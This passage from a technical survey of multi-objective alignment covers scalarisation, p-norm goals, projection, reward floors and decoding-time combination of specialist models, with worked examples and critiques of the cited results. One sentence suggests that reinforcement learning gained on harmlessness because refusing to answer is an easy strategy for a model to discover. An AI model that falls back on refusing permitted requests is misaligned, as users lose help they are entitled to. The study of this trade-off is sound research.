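The KL penalty has the same stabilising effect. At β = 0.1, average helpfulness is 0.48 when the weight on helpfulness is 0.5, 0.68 when it is 0.55, and 0.83 when it is 0.6. The instability returns when the penalty is weaker. At β = 0.01, a weight of only 0.51 raises average helpfulness to 0.88.

Qiu and colleagues recommend *Tchebycheff scalarisation* instead, which measures how far each objective falls short of its own best possible value and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

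$$\min_\pi\;\max_i\;\lambda_i\big(V_i^*-V_i(\pi)\big).$$

Here V_i(π) is the policy's average on objective i, V_i* is the highest achievable average and λ_i is the weight. (The original formula also adds a tiny constant to each shortfall.) In the example, both highest averages are 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two weighted shortfalls are equal when the policy gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, so the weights control the mixture. If the policy must choose a single response, the same rule selects C whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625.

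The rule is also useful when a model's limitations make the achievable set non-convex. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies a close variant that minimises the largest weighted loss, assuming that all losses are positive. It proves that a solution is a local optimum of this rule for some positive weights if and only if no nearby solution improves every objective. The guarantee is local because finding global solutions to non-convex problems is NP-hard in general.

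### Goals that reward balance

A developer may want balanced averages without knowing which weights would produce them. The *p-norm* family of goals expresses this with a single number p ≤ 1. For non-negative values v₁, …, v_m and importance weights α_i that add up to one,

$$M_p(v)=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At p = 1, the weighted power mean is the weighted sum. Lower values of p give more influence to objectives that are doing badly. The limit as p approaches 0 is a weighted geometric mean. As p goes to −∞, only the worst objective counts and the weights α no longer matter. MaxMin-RLHF applies this worst-case goal to groups of users, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) connects it to planning for the worst of several possible models of the environment.

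To see the effect of p, suppose B scores only 0.5 on harmlessness and C is unavailable. With equal importance weights and no penalty, the best policies are:

| p | Probability of A | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 41% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| −∞ | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) note in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the best policy for a non-linear goal of this kind may have to randomise. For most such goals, no single reward ranks all policies correctly, but a weighted sum can still have the same optimum. If a goal increases with every objective, its best policy must be Pareto optimal, since a policy that dominated it would score higher. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective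 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for long-run average costs and shows that, with K objectives, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. By the separation argument, a Pareto-optimal policy is also optimal for some weighting.

The remaining problem is to find that weighting. When M_p is smooth, the right weights are proportional to its slopes at the optimum, α_i v_i^(p−1). An objective with a low value therefore gets a high weight, but computing that weight requires knowing the optimal values. For the worst-objective goal in the last table, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the right weights are about 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.71 for harmlessness, which would be hard to guess from the instruction to treat the objectives equally. Training on that weighted sum gives both objectives an average of one third.

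Like max-min training, goals with p below 1 depend on where each reward's scale starts, which can't be learned from comparisons. Adding 0.5 to every harmlessness score doesn't change the optimum for a weighted sum, but it raises A's probability from one third to two thirds when the goal is to maximize the worst objective.

### Finding the weights by projection

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, reach p-norm goals by solving a sequence of weighted sums. They collect the penalised values of a policy in a vector S(π) = (J₁(π), …, J_m(π)) and define a *target set* of vectors that are good enough:

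$$W=\{z\ge 0:\;M_p(z)\ge c\}.$$

The developer chooses the required level c, and the method looks for the policy whose vector is closest to W. It repeats four steps:

1. Train or construct the best policy for the current weighted sum, starting with equal weights in the version they tested.
2. Estimate that policy's vector of values and average it with the vectors from earlier rounds.
3. Find the point of W nearest to this average.
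4. Use the direction from the average to that point as the new weights, rescaled to add up to one.

The final policy uses one of the policies from all rounds, chosen at random. In the example with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4), the method can be applied to the worst-objective goal with c = 0.5 and no penalty. A and B tie under equal weights, so the first round could pick either. If it picks A, the nearest point in the target set W is (1, 0.5). The direction from A to that point puts all the weight on harmlessness, so the second round picks B. The average of the two rounds is (0.5, 0.5), which is in W, and the final policy chooses A or B with equal probability.

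Xiong and Singh's first formula applies M_p to the rewards of each individual response, and under it the worst-objective goal would favour C. The algorithm instead applies M_p to average rewards, so it optimises a different goal. Because M_p is concave, its value at the average rewards is never below the average of its values for individual responses. A policy can therefore score well by the algorithm's measure while many of its answers are badly unbalanced.

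The choice of c matters too. If c is the highest achievable level, a policy that reaches the target set is optimal for the p-norm. If c is lower, the method does not push the policy to improve further once it is inside the set. If c is higher, no policy can reach the set, so the method minimises the straight-line distance to it, which may favour a different trade-off. For the worst-objective goal with m objectives, Xiong and Singh prove that an error in c lowers the worst value by at most (√m + 1) times the error. With two objectives, an error of 0.1 lowers the worst value by at most about 0.24.

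### Why the projection method converges

Assume for now that the rewards are known and some policy reaches the target set. Let d_T be the distance from the average vector to W after T rounds, and let L be an upper limit on the distance between any round's vector and the projected point. The new policy is the best one in the direction of W, so its vector lies at least as far in that direction as the nearest point of W does. Expanding the square of the new distance therefore produces a cross term that is zero or negative, which leaves

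$$T^2 d_T^2\;\le\;(T-1)^2 d_{T-1}^2+L^2.$$

Summing over all rounds gives d_T ≤ L/√T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. The random mixture of policies does at least as well as the average vector, because mixing can only reduce the total penalty.

Learning the rewards from limited data adds another error. The offline theorem assumes Bradley–Terry judges, a fixed set of M comparisons for each objective, and rewards that are linear in known features. It also assumes a known policy under which every reward has the same known average, which fixes each reward's constant offset. With high probability, the final policy's distance from W exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most a term of order 1/√M plus a term of order 1/√T.

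The factor in front of 1/√M depends on how well the comparisons cover the features. If the comparisons never vary some feature, the factor grows with M and the bound becomes useless. The factor also grows exponentially with the maximum length allowed for the reward's parameter vector.

In the online version, the model generates new pairs of responses in every round and people compare them. The method can also learn the importance weights α by asking people which objective differs most between the two responses, but the developer still has to supply p and c. Xiong and Singh assume that people choose that objective according to a specific formula, and that responses from the optimal policy and the reference policy differ noticeably on every objective. The excess distance again falls as 1/√T, but the constant includes powers of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is already about 22,000, so the theorem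 establishes eventual convergence but is little help in predicting results after a realistic number of rounds.

### Several groups with different goals

The method extends to groups of users who agree on the rewards but differ in α, p and c, so that each group has its own target set. Under the *consensus* goal, the policy should get as close as possible to the region where all these sets overlap. In the example, suppose one group wants both averages to be at least 0.4, and another wants a weighted sum of at least 0.55 with a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies both groups exactly.

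If the sets don't overlap, the developer may prefer to minimise a combined measure of each group's distance from its own set. A parameter q ≥ 1 controls how much the worst-served groups count. The guarantee weakens as q rises, because the error left after T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/(2q)). At q = 2, halving this error takes 16 times as many rounds.

### How well projection works on language models

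Xiong and Singh tested a simplified version on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained one model each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and in every round combined the models' output probabilities according to the current weights. They used seven rounds and estimated average rewards from 100 samples. This version averages the weights, rather than the value vectors, over rounds, so the convergence theorem doesn't directly cover it.

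The table shows distances from the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness with p = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Lower is better.

| Importance weights α | Projection | Combined probabilities, weights α | Averaged parameters, weights α | Training on the p-norm of each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
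| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

Projection does best in every row, but its model in each round is itself the combination for a single set of weights, so the result is not evidence against weighted sums. The comparison shows that α is the wrong choice of weights when the goal is a p-norm with p below 1. The last column is also a poor test of training for balance in every response, because the score uses averages and training replaced all negative rewards with zero, which may have left the model little to learn from.

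Other results were more mixed. With harmlessness and humour, projection and the combination with weights α were within 0.01 of each other for three of the five weightings. On the worst-objective goal, projection beat max-min training for harmlessness and helpfulness, where the lower of the two objectives' scores was 0.034 against −0.135. For harmlessness and humour, projection did worse, with 1.097 against 1.146, although Xiong and Singh describe their method as better overall. With two groups, projection came closer to the shared target than a variant of max-min training in seven of ten comparisons. The paper gives no error bars for these figures.

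### Setting floors instead of weights

Another way to choose a trade-off is to maximise one objective subject to minimum levels, or floors, for the others:

$$\max_\pi\;J_1(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]\ge b_k\ \text{ for every other objective } k.$$

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that users rarely know what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means in practice. A floor is easier to interpret because the developer can measure whether the model meets it.

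Floors can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even when the policy has to choose a single response. Setting each floor to a Pareto-optimal policy's own average reaches that policy, because any other policy that met the floors and did better on the first objective would dominate it. In the example, maximising helpfulness with a harmlessness floor of 0.4 and no randomising selects C.

If any distribution over responses is allowed, a weighted sum can reach the same policy as a set of floors. The standard solution gives each floor a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0, which rises when the policy misses the floor and falls when the policy exceeds it. For given multipliers, the best policy is the optimum for the reward r₁ + Σ_k λ_k r_k, which is a weighted sum with a somewhat weaker penalty once the weights are rescaled to add up to one. In the example with β = 0.1, a harmlessness floor of 0.3 gives a multiplier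 of about 0.91, or weights of 0.52 and 0.48, and the policy averages 0.69 on helpfulness. But if the policy has to choose a single response, no multiplier selects C, because the multipliers only produce weighted sums. A solver would then have to search the responses directly.

### MOPO

Agnihotri and colleagues' method, MOPO, applies this idea to comparison data without fitting rewards. It computes a separate Borda score for each objective, which is the average probability that the policy's response beats one from the policy that generated the data. (Xiong and Singh use the same abbreviation for their projection method.)

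Estimates from limited data can make a policy appear to meet a floor when it doesn't. MOPO therefore applies each floor to a pessimistic estimate, which it gets by reweighting the data to make the objective's estimated value as low as possible within a KL limit. After adjusting the multipliers, it trains the model to imitate the responses in the data, giving more weight to those the optimal policy would produce more often.

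Agnihotri and colleagues guarantee that the solution is Pareto optimal if the floors are high enough relative to the initial policy's position on the front. Using this condition requires knowing the front in advance, and they acknowledge that it is too conservative and takes a lot of work to check. With a KL penalty, a simpler argument works for any floors that some policy can meet. A policy that matched the solution on the penalised first objective and on all the others would also meet the floors and be just as good. Since the optimum is unique, it would have to be the same policy.

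This argument concerns win rates. Agnihotri and colleagues extend their result to average rewards by assuming that a higher average reward always means a higher win rate, which is false in general. Suppose the competing response always has a reward of 0. A policy that alternates between rewards of 5 and −1 has an average of 2 and wins 63% of comparisons. A policy that always gets 1 has a lower average but wins 73%.

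In practice, MOPO periodically resets its floors to a fraction of what a recent policy achieved, and makes that policy the new reference policy. This avoids a search for suitable floors, but a developer can no longer treat the final floors as requirements chosen in advance.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows average normalised rewards on a dialogue task.

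| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context, which puts reward levels in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Hypervolume maximisation, which trains a varied set of policies | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
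| MODPO, a weighted-sum version of DPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

MOPO beats the weighted-sum method on all three objectives. The trade-offs that a weighted sum can't reach don't explain this, because no policy can beat the true optimum of a weighted sum with positive weights on every objective. The weighted-sum model either stopped short of its optimum or stayed closer to the original model. The second explanation is plausible because MOPO keeps updating its reference policy, so its penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model. A fair comparison would report that distance for both methods. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes the algorithm as scaling to models with several billion parameters.

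A floor on an average still permits very bad individual responses. In the example, with a harmlessness floor of 0.3 and no penalty, the best policy gives A, the most harmful response, 70% of the time. A developer can instead set a floor on the share of responses that reach a minimum score. This share is the average of a reward that is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, so the same theory and algorithms apply. If at least 95% of responses must score 0.4 or more on harmlessness, the most helpful policy gives C 95% of the time and A the other 5%.

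## How can separately trained models be combined into the optimum for any weighting?

Projection and floors both reduce to weighted sums, and each new weighting normally requires another training run. Shi and colleagues asked whether a developer could avoid this retraining given only the reference policy and a separate model trained on each objective, without access to the reward functions. Their method, *multi-objective decoding* (MOD), combines the models' output probabilities while generating text. In the ideal case, this combination is exactly the optimal policy for any chosen weighting.

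### From probabilities back to rewards

Call the model trained for objective i a specialist, π_i. The ideal case assumes that all specialists started from the same reference policy, had the same penalty strength β, and reached their optima. Rearranging the formula for the penalised optimum, with normalising constant Z_i, then gives each specialist's reward on one prompt:

$$r_i(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z_i.$$

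The last term is the same for every response, so the specialist's probabilities reveal its reward up to a constant. Constants don't affect the optimal policy. We can therefore put these recovered rewards into the formula for π_w:

$$\pi_w(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_i w_i r_i(y)\Big)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)^{w_i}=\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

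The reference policy cancels in the last step because the weights add up to one. The optimum is the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, with the results rescaled to add up to one.

The table applies this to the running example at β = 0.1 with equal weights.

| Response | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Plain average | Product before rescaling | Product after rescaling |
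|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.3% | 0.0000002% | 49.7% | 0.000045 | 0.7% |
| B | 0.0000002% | 99.3% | 49.7% | 0.000045 | 0.7% |
| C | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0067 | 98.7% |

Neither specialist outputs C more than 0.7% of the time, but their product outputs it 98.7% of the time, as would a model trained on the equal-weight sum. The product favours C because each specialist gives it a low probability but gives the other's most likely response a probability near zero. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, combining the same two specialists gives C a probability of 73.1%, which again matches the trained optimum.

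The algebra also covers a change of penalty strength. If specialist i was trained at β_i and the developer now wants β, then

$$\pi_w(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)^{w_i\beta_i/\beta}.$$

The reference policy no longer cancels out, so the developer has to run it too. Shi and colleagues note that decoding-time realignment, an earlier method, is the single-objective case.

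### Why multiplying works and averaging doesn't

The exact formula for the value gap gives a second way to see the result. For each objective, a policy's penalised value J_i(π) falls short of the specialist's value V_i by β KL(π‖π_i). Weighting these values and adding them gives

$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_i w_i V_i-\beta\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

The best policy for w is therefore the one with the smallest weighted divergence from the specialists. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows, as part of a theorem about a family of divergences, that the rescaled product is the unique minimiser.

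The smallest possible divergence is −log S_w, where S_w is the sum of the products before rescaling. S_w equals one if the specialists are identical and shrinks as they differ more. In the example it is about 0.0068. Each specialist achieves 0.89 on its own objective, and the difference between them lowers this by 0.1 × log(1/0.0068) ≈ 0.50, which gives the 0.39 found earlier for the compromise.

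A plain average of the probabilities minimises the divergence in the other direction, Σ w_i KL(π_i‖π). This divergence heavily penalises leaving out anything a specialist would produce, so the average keeps both A and B. Its average reward is the weighted mean of the specialists' average rewards, so it can't exceed that of the better specialist. Chan and colleagues make this argument for accuracy on tasks with right and wrong answers. In the example, the plain average has a penalised value of −0.03, below the reference policy's 0.17.

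### Other penalties

Some alignment methods replace the KL divergence with another *f-divergence*,

$$I_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big),$$

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the usual penalty, which this literature calls the reverse KL divergence. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between two responses can't improve the penalised value, so r_i(y) − βf′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for all responses. This again reveals the reward up to a constant, and the same substitution gives

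$$\pi_w(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\Big(\sum_i w_i\,f'\!\Big(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)-Z\Big).$$

Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of f's derivative, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation requires f to be smooth and strongly convex. It must also be a barrier function, because a response's reward can't be recovered from a probability of zero.

In the table, u_i is short for π_ref(y)/π_i(y).

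| Penalty | f(x) | Slope f′(x) | Optimal policy π_w(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | x log x | log x + 1 | e^(−Z) ∏ π_i(y)^(w_i) |
| Forward KL | −log x | −1/x | π_ref(y) / (Z + Σ w_i u_i) |
| Jensen–Shannon | x log x − (x + 1) log((x + 1)/2) | log(2x/(1 + x)) | π_ref(y) / (e^Z ∏ (1 + u_i)^(w_i) − 1) |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | ((1 − α)x + α − x^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)) | (1 − x^(−α))/α | π_ref(y) (αZ + Σ w_i u_i^α)^(−1/α) |

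(Shi and colleagues print f for the α-divergence with the opposite sign, which would make it concave, but their slope and policy are correct.)

Z only rescales the product under reverse KL, but it is inside the formula under the other penalties, so leaving it out changes the policy. In the running example with a forward KL penalty at β = 0.1, the exact equal-weight combination would produce C 87.6% of the time. Dropping Z and rescaling the results to add up to one would lower that to 49%. Finding Z is easy for three responses but practically impossible over all possible texts.

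### The key theorem

To get rid of Z, Shi and colleagues change the problem from finding a distribution to finding one good response. Their method picks the response with the highest score

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\Big(\sum_i w_i\,f'\!\Big(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)\Big),$$

which is the exact policy without Z. The key theorem states that, for some number c, this response solves

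$$\max_y\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_w(y)\ge c.$$

In other words, it is the response most likely under the reference policy among those whose weighted sum of rewards is at least c. The aim is to get enough reward and otherwise stay close to what the reference model would write.

The proof sets c to the reward of the chosen response. The score equals π_ref(y) times an increasing function of R_w(y). If another response had a reward of at least c and a higher reference probability, its score would be higher and it would have been chosen instead.

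The theorem alone doesn't show that MOD improves on the unaligned reference policy, because the developer doesn't choose c. That policy's most likely response also solves the problem when c equals that response's reward.

With the usual KL penalty, the highest-scoring response maximises R_w(y) + β log π_ref(y), which is the original objective J_w for a policy that always gives y. MOD's ideal choice is thus the best *single* response for the original objective, and β determines the reward floor. Suppose the reference policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. At equal weights, the highest-scoring response is C when β = 0.1, which makes the floor 0.5, and A when β = 1, which makes it 0.

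Always giving the best single response, y, still achieves a lower value than sampling from π_w. The gap is β log(1/π_w(y)), which in the original example is 0.001 at β = 0.1 but 0.79 at β = 1. It can be much larger for long texts, since even the most likely long text usually has a tiny probability. A developer who cares about the penalised objective therefore does better to sample from the product.

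### Generating text one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nobody can score every possible response. MOD therefore applies its rule at each step. With the KL penalty, every specialist reads the prompt x and the text so far, and the next token is the s that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\log\pi_i(s\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where y_{<t} is the text so far. All specialists then read the extended text and the process repeats. The published algorithm can keep several partial texts in play, but the experiments kept only one. This step-by-step search is an approximation and may miss the best complete response.

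Changing the weights requires no retraining, but the developer must keep every specialist in memory and run each one for every token. At two bytes per parameter, three 7-billion-parameter models need about 42 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one. Specialists that differ from a shared base model only by small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, need much less memory. *Merge and Guide* (2025) names the extra time and memory as a main drawback of MOD and instead merges several guiding models into one.

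The specialists must split text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with 7 billion parameters and two general models with 13 billion, one of them trained for safety. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1% of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and its score on a maths benchmark rose from 33 to 44. But at equal weights it solved only 22.0% of the programming problems, fewer than any of the three models. The derivation doesn't cover models of different sizes, because they can't have started from the same reference policy.

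### Retraining for each weighting

The obvious alternative is to train a separate model for each weighting, using reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *MODPO*, which also trains one model per weighting but uses a version of DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

MODPO needs comparisons for one objective, k, and reward models for the others. At the optimum for w, the weighted sum of rewards equals β log(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Solving for the reward on objective k gives

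$$r_k(y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,r_i(y)\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

If y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry loss is therefore

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\big(r_i(y^+)-r_i(y^-)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

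This is the ordinary DPO loss with a margin for the other objectives. In the running example, A is better than C by 0.5 on helpfulness and worse by 1.5 on harmlessness. At equal weights, the loss is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios between A and C is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.5. The model then prefers C to A by a factor of e^(0.5/β), or about 148 at β = 0.1, even though most of the comparisons it trained on favour A.

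With unlimited data, exact reward models and a policy that can represent any distribution, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. Shi and colleagues point out that this optimum is also the product that MOD computes from several networks. MODPO trains a single network to approximate that product.

Zhou and colleagues trained one MODPO model for a safety task in 4.0 GPU-hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. For long answers to questions, MODPO took 9.4 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 34.0. In a safety test with simulated judges, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of reinforcement learning. MODPO did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing to answer is an easy strategy to discover. With β = 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models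 had also moved somewhat further from the reference policy.

MODPO also outperformed DPO trained with a weighted mixture of the helpfulness and harmlessness losses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the mixture did worse because learning from two noisy datasets at once is harder. Another explanation, based on the Borda theorem, is that mixing the losses fits a pooled reward instead of the weighted sum of the rewards.

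### How MOD compares with retraining

Shi and colleagues compared Pareto fronts from all three approaches in 2024, using models with 7 billion parameters:

- For the quality and faithfulness of summaries, MOD's front was generally above that of reinforcement learning across eleven weightings.
- For harmlessness and humour in an assistant, reinforcement learning on the weighted sum did better than MOD.
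- For helpfulness and harmlessness on a safety dataset, MODPO was slightly ahead of MOD.

Covering eleven weightings of two objectives takes two trained models with MOD, compared with eleven with retraining. Each run of reinforcement learning took 18 hours and each run of DPO or MODPO took 3, on a few GPUs. MOD therefore takes less training time when users want many weightings. A developer who needs only one weighting can retrain for it and then run a single model.

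The fronts plot only average rewards, so they don't show which method comes closest to the penalised optimum. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure MOD's divergence from the reference policy because their version picks tokens deterministically instead of sampling them. In the ideal case, all three methods have the same target policy, so a higher front means either that training missed the optimum or that one method moved further from the reference policy. The first two tests also used the training reward models for scoring, which would hide any exploitation of those models' errors.

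### Steering a large model with small ones

MOD still requires training a full specialist for each objective, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Shi and colleagues also describe a variant that reduces this compute by training small specialists and using them to steer a large model. It multiplies the large model's probabilities by ∏ π_i(y)^(w_i)/π_small(y), where π_small is the small model before alignment. This ratio estimates exp(R_w(y)/β), and the large model replaces the reference policy.

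*GenARM*, a method by Xu and colleagues, trains the small models directly as reward models. Each is a language model whose log-probability for a text serves as the reward, so it can score every possible next token. With a frozen base model π_base and small models ρ_i, the combination is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\prod_i\rho_i(y)^{w_i/\beta}.$$

If the small models represent the rewards exactly, this is again the optimum for the weighted sum.

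*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate reward models with one that takes the weighting as an input. A small matrix inside the model's adapter changes with the weighting. In each training step, the algorithm draws a random weighting and minimises the correspondingly weighted sum of the model's losses on each objective's comparisons. Generating text then requires only the base model and one reward model. With three objectives, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, compared with 48 for GenARM and 59 for the small-specialist version of MOD. *UniARM* (2026) also works towards a single reward model for all objectives.

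PARM's guarantees are much weaker than MOD's. One theorem shows that its adapter can express more kinds of change than a standard adapter of the same rank. The other guarantee is that a model minimising the weighted loss is Pareto optimal, but only in how well it predicts each objective's comparisons. The resulting policy may not have the best trade-off between rewards.

The loss has a deeper problem, because adding the objectives' losses with weights w is the same as fitting one reward to a dataset in which objective i supplies a share w_i of the comparisons. PARM's target is therefore a pooled reward, with a different pool for each weighting. If the two groups that judged responses D and E earlier were objectives, weighted by their shares, even a perfectly trained PARM would wrongly rank D first, whereas combining separate rewards would give the correct order. In the ideal case, separately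 trained rewards add up, although Lin and colleagues argue that separately trained reward models can conflict when combined.

In practice, imperfect training may matter more than this difference in targets. Lin and colleagues found that PARM did better than GenARM and MOD on a safety task with the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods with the same base model and dataset, alongside its own method, CAGE, and found the reverse order. The two measures are *hypervolume*, which is the area that a method's front covers, measured from a fixed point, and the average weighted sum of rewards across the weightings.

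| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Weighted reward, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, Chen and colleagues | Weighted reward, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 114.1 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 110.7 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 102.6 | 0.502 |
| CAGE | – | – | 261.3 | 0.795 |

The two papers' scores are on different scales, but that should not change the order of the methods. Chen and colleagues describe MOD as combining the models' parameters, which is a different method, so it is unclear what their MOD row measures. Neither measure subtracts the penalty for moving away from the base model, so a method can also score higher by moving further from it. These results don't settle whether PARM is better than MOD.

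CAGE treats the choice of each token as a game with one player per objective. Each player offers a bonus for every candidate token, up to the token's weighted reward, and the base model's probabilities shift towards tokens with higher total bonuses. A player's payoff is the token's reward minus the bonus. Chen and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium policy. With J objectives, this policy maximises the weighted sum minus J times the usual KL penalty and minus J times an extra penalty for pushing any token far below its original probability. It therefore differs from π_w, and the extra penalty remains even with a single objective. Their algorithm reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an equilibrium, provided that it converges. CAGE's large lead on the safety task nearly disappeared on an assistant task with three objectives, where its hypervolume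 was 7.26 against GenARM's 7.17.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) covers cases where nobody has specified the weights. Its method generates text in short blocks and uses estimates of the finished response's reward to choose each block to do as well as possible under the least favourable weighting. It therefore pursues a max-min goal instead of the optimum for a given weighting.

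### Sampling from the exact product

Chan and colleagues keep the product as the target and improve the sampling. The token rule rescales the probabilities at every step, which discards information about how much the models disagreed at that step. Their method, *sequential Monte Carlo*, puts this information back:

1. Start several copies of an empty response, each with an importance weight of one.
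2. Extend each copy with a token sampled from the token-by-token product.
3. Multiply the copy's importance weight by the sum of the products over all possible tokens, before rescaling. This sum is one where the models agree and smaller where they disagree.
4. When the importance weights become very uneven, replace the copies with a random draw that favours those with high weights.

As the number of copies grows, the weighted sample converges to the exact product over whole responses. With ideal specialists, it would therefore converge to π_w. The method also works for models that use different tokens, by generating text one byte at a time.

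Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-2, an early language model, and two prompts that ask for a favourite physicist and a favourite author. Among 200 completions, the token rule gave higher scores to vague phrases that could follow either prompt, while the exact product over whole responses gave higher scores to people who were both physicists and authors, such as Carl Sagan. When the model was prompted for someone who was both, its probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the exact product's scores and 0.09 with the token rule's.

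Larger tests combined pairs of models or prompts on tasks such as maths problems and database queries, using ten copies. The combinations usually beat the better member of the pair, except on multiple-choice questions, and products did better than plain averages. More accurate sampling mostly improved the products' results. These were general-purpose models with no separate alignment objectives, so the tests don't show how much the method would improve MOD. The method would also multiply MOD's computation, since every specialist has to process every copy.

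## What breaks the guarantee for combined models?

Sampling from the exact product is worth the extra computation only if the product is the optimum for the chosen weighting. The proof assumes that each specialist's reward can be recovered from its probabilities. This is impossible if the penalty lets probabilities fall to zero, and the recovered reward is distorted if a specialist stops short of its optimum or if the specialists started from different models. Even with perfect specialists, generating text token by token adds another error.

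### Penalties that erase the record

Shi and colleagues illustrate the first problem with training that has no penalty. Add the off-topic reply, X, to the running example, and suppose that either C or X scores 0.5 on both objectives while the other scores 0. Without a penalty, the helpfulness specialist always gives A and the harmlessness specialist always gives B, whichever of C and X is the good compromise. The product of their probabilities is zero for every response, so it can't be rescaled. Any method that uses only the models gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output. In one of the cases it gives the good compromise at most half the time, and at equal weights it averages at most 0.25 when 0.5 was possible.

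A KL penalty prevents this because it keeps every response at a positive probability, but a chi-squared penalty, with f(x) = ½(x − 1)², can give a response zero probability. The table shows the helpfulness specialist at β = 0.1 when C is the good compromise and the reference policy is uniform over the four responses.

| Response | Helpfulness | Probability, KL penalty | Probability, chi-squared penalty |
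|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 99.3% | 100% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.67% | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0.0045% | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0.0000002% | 0 |

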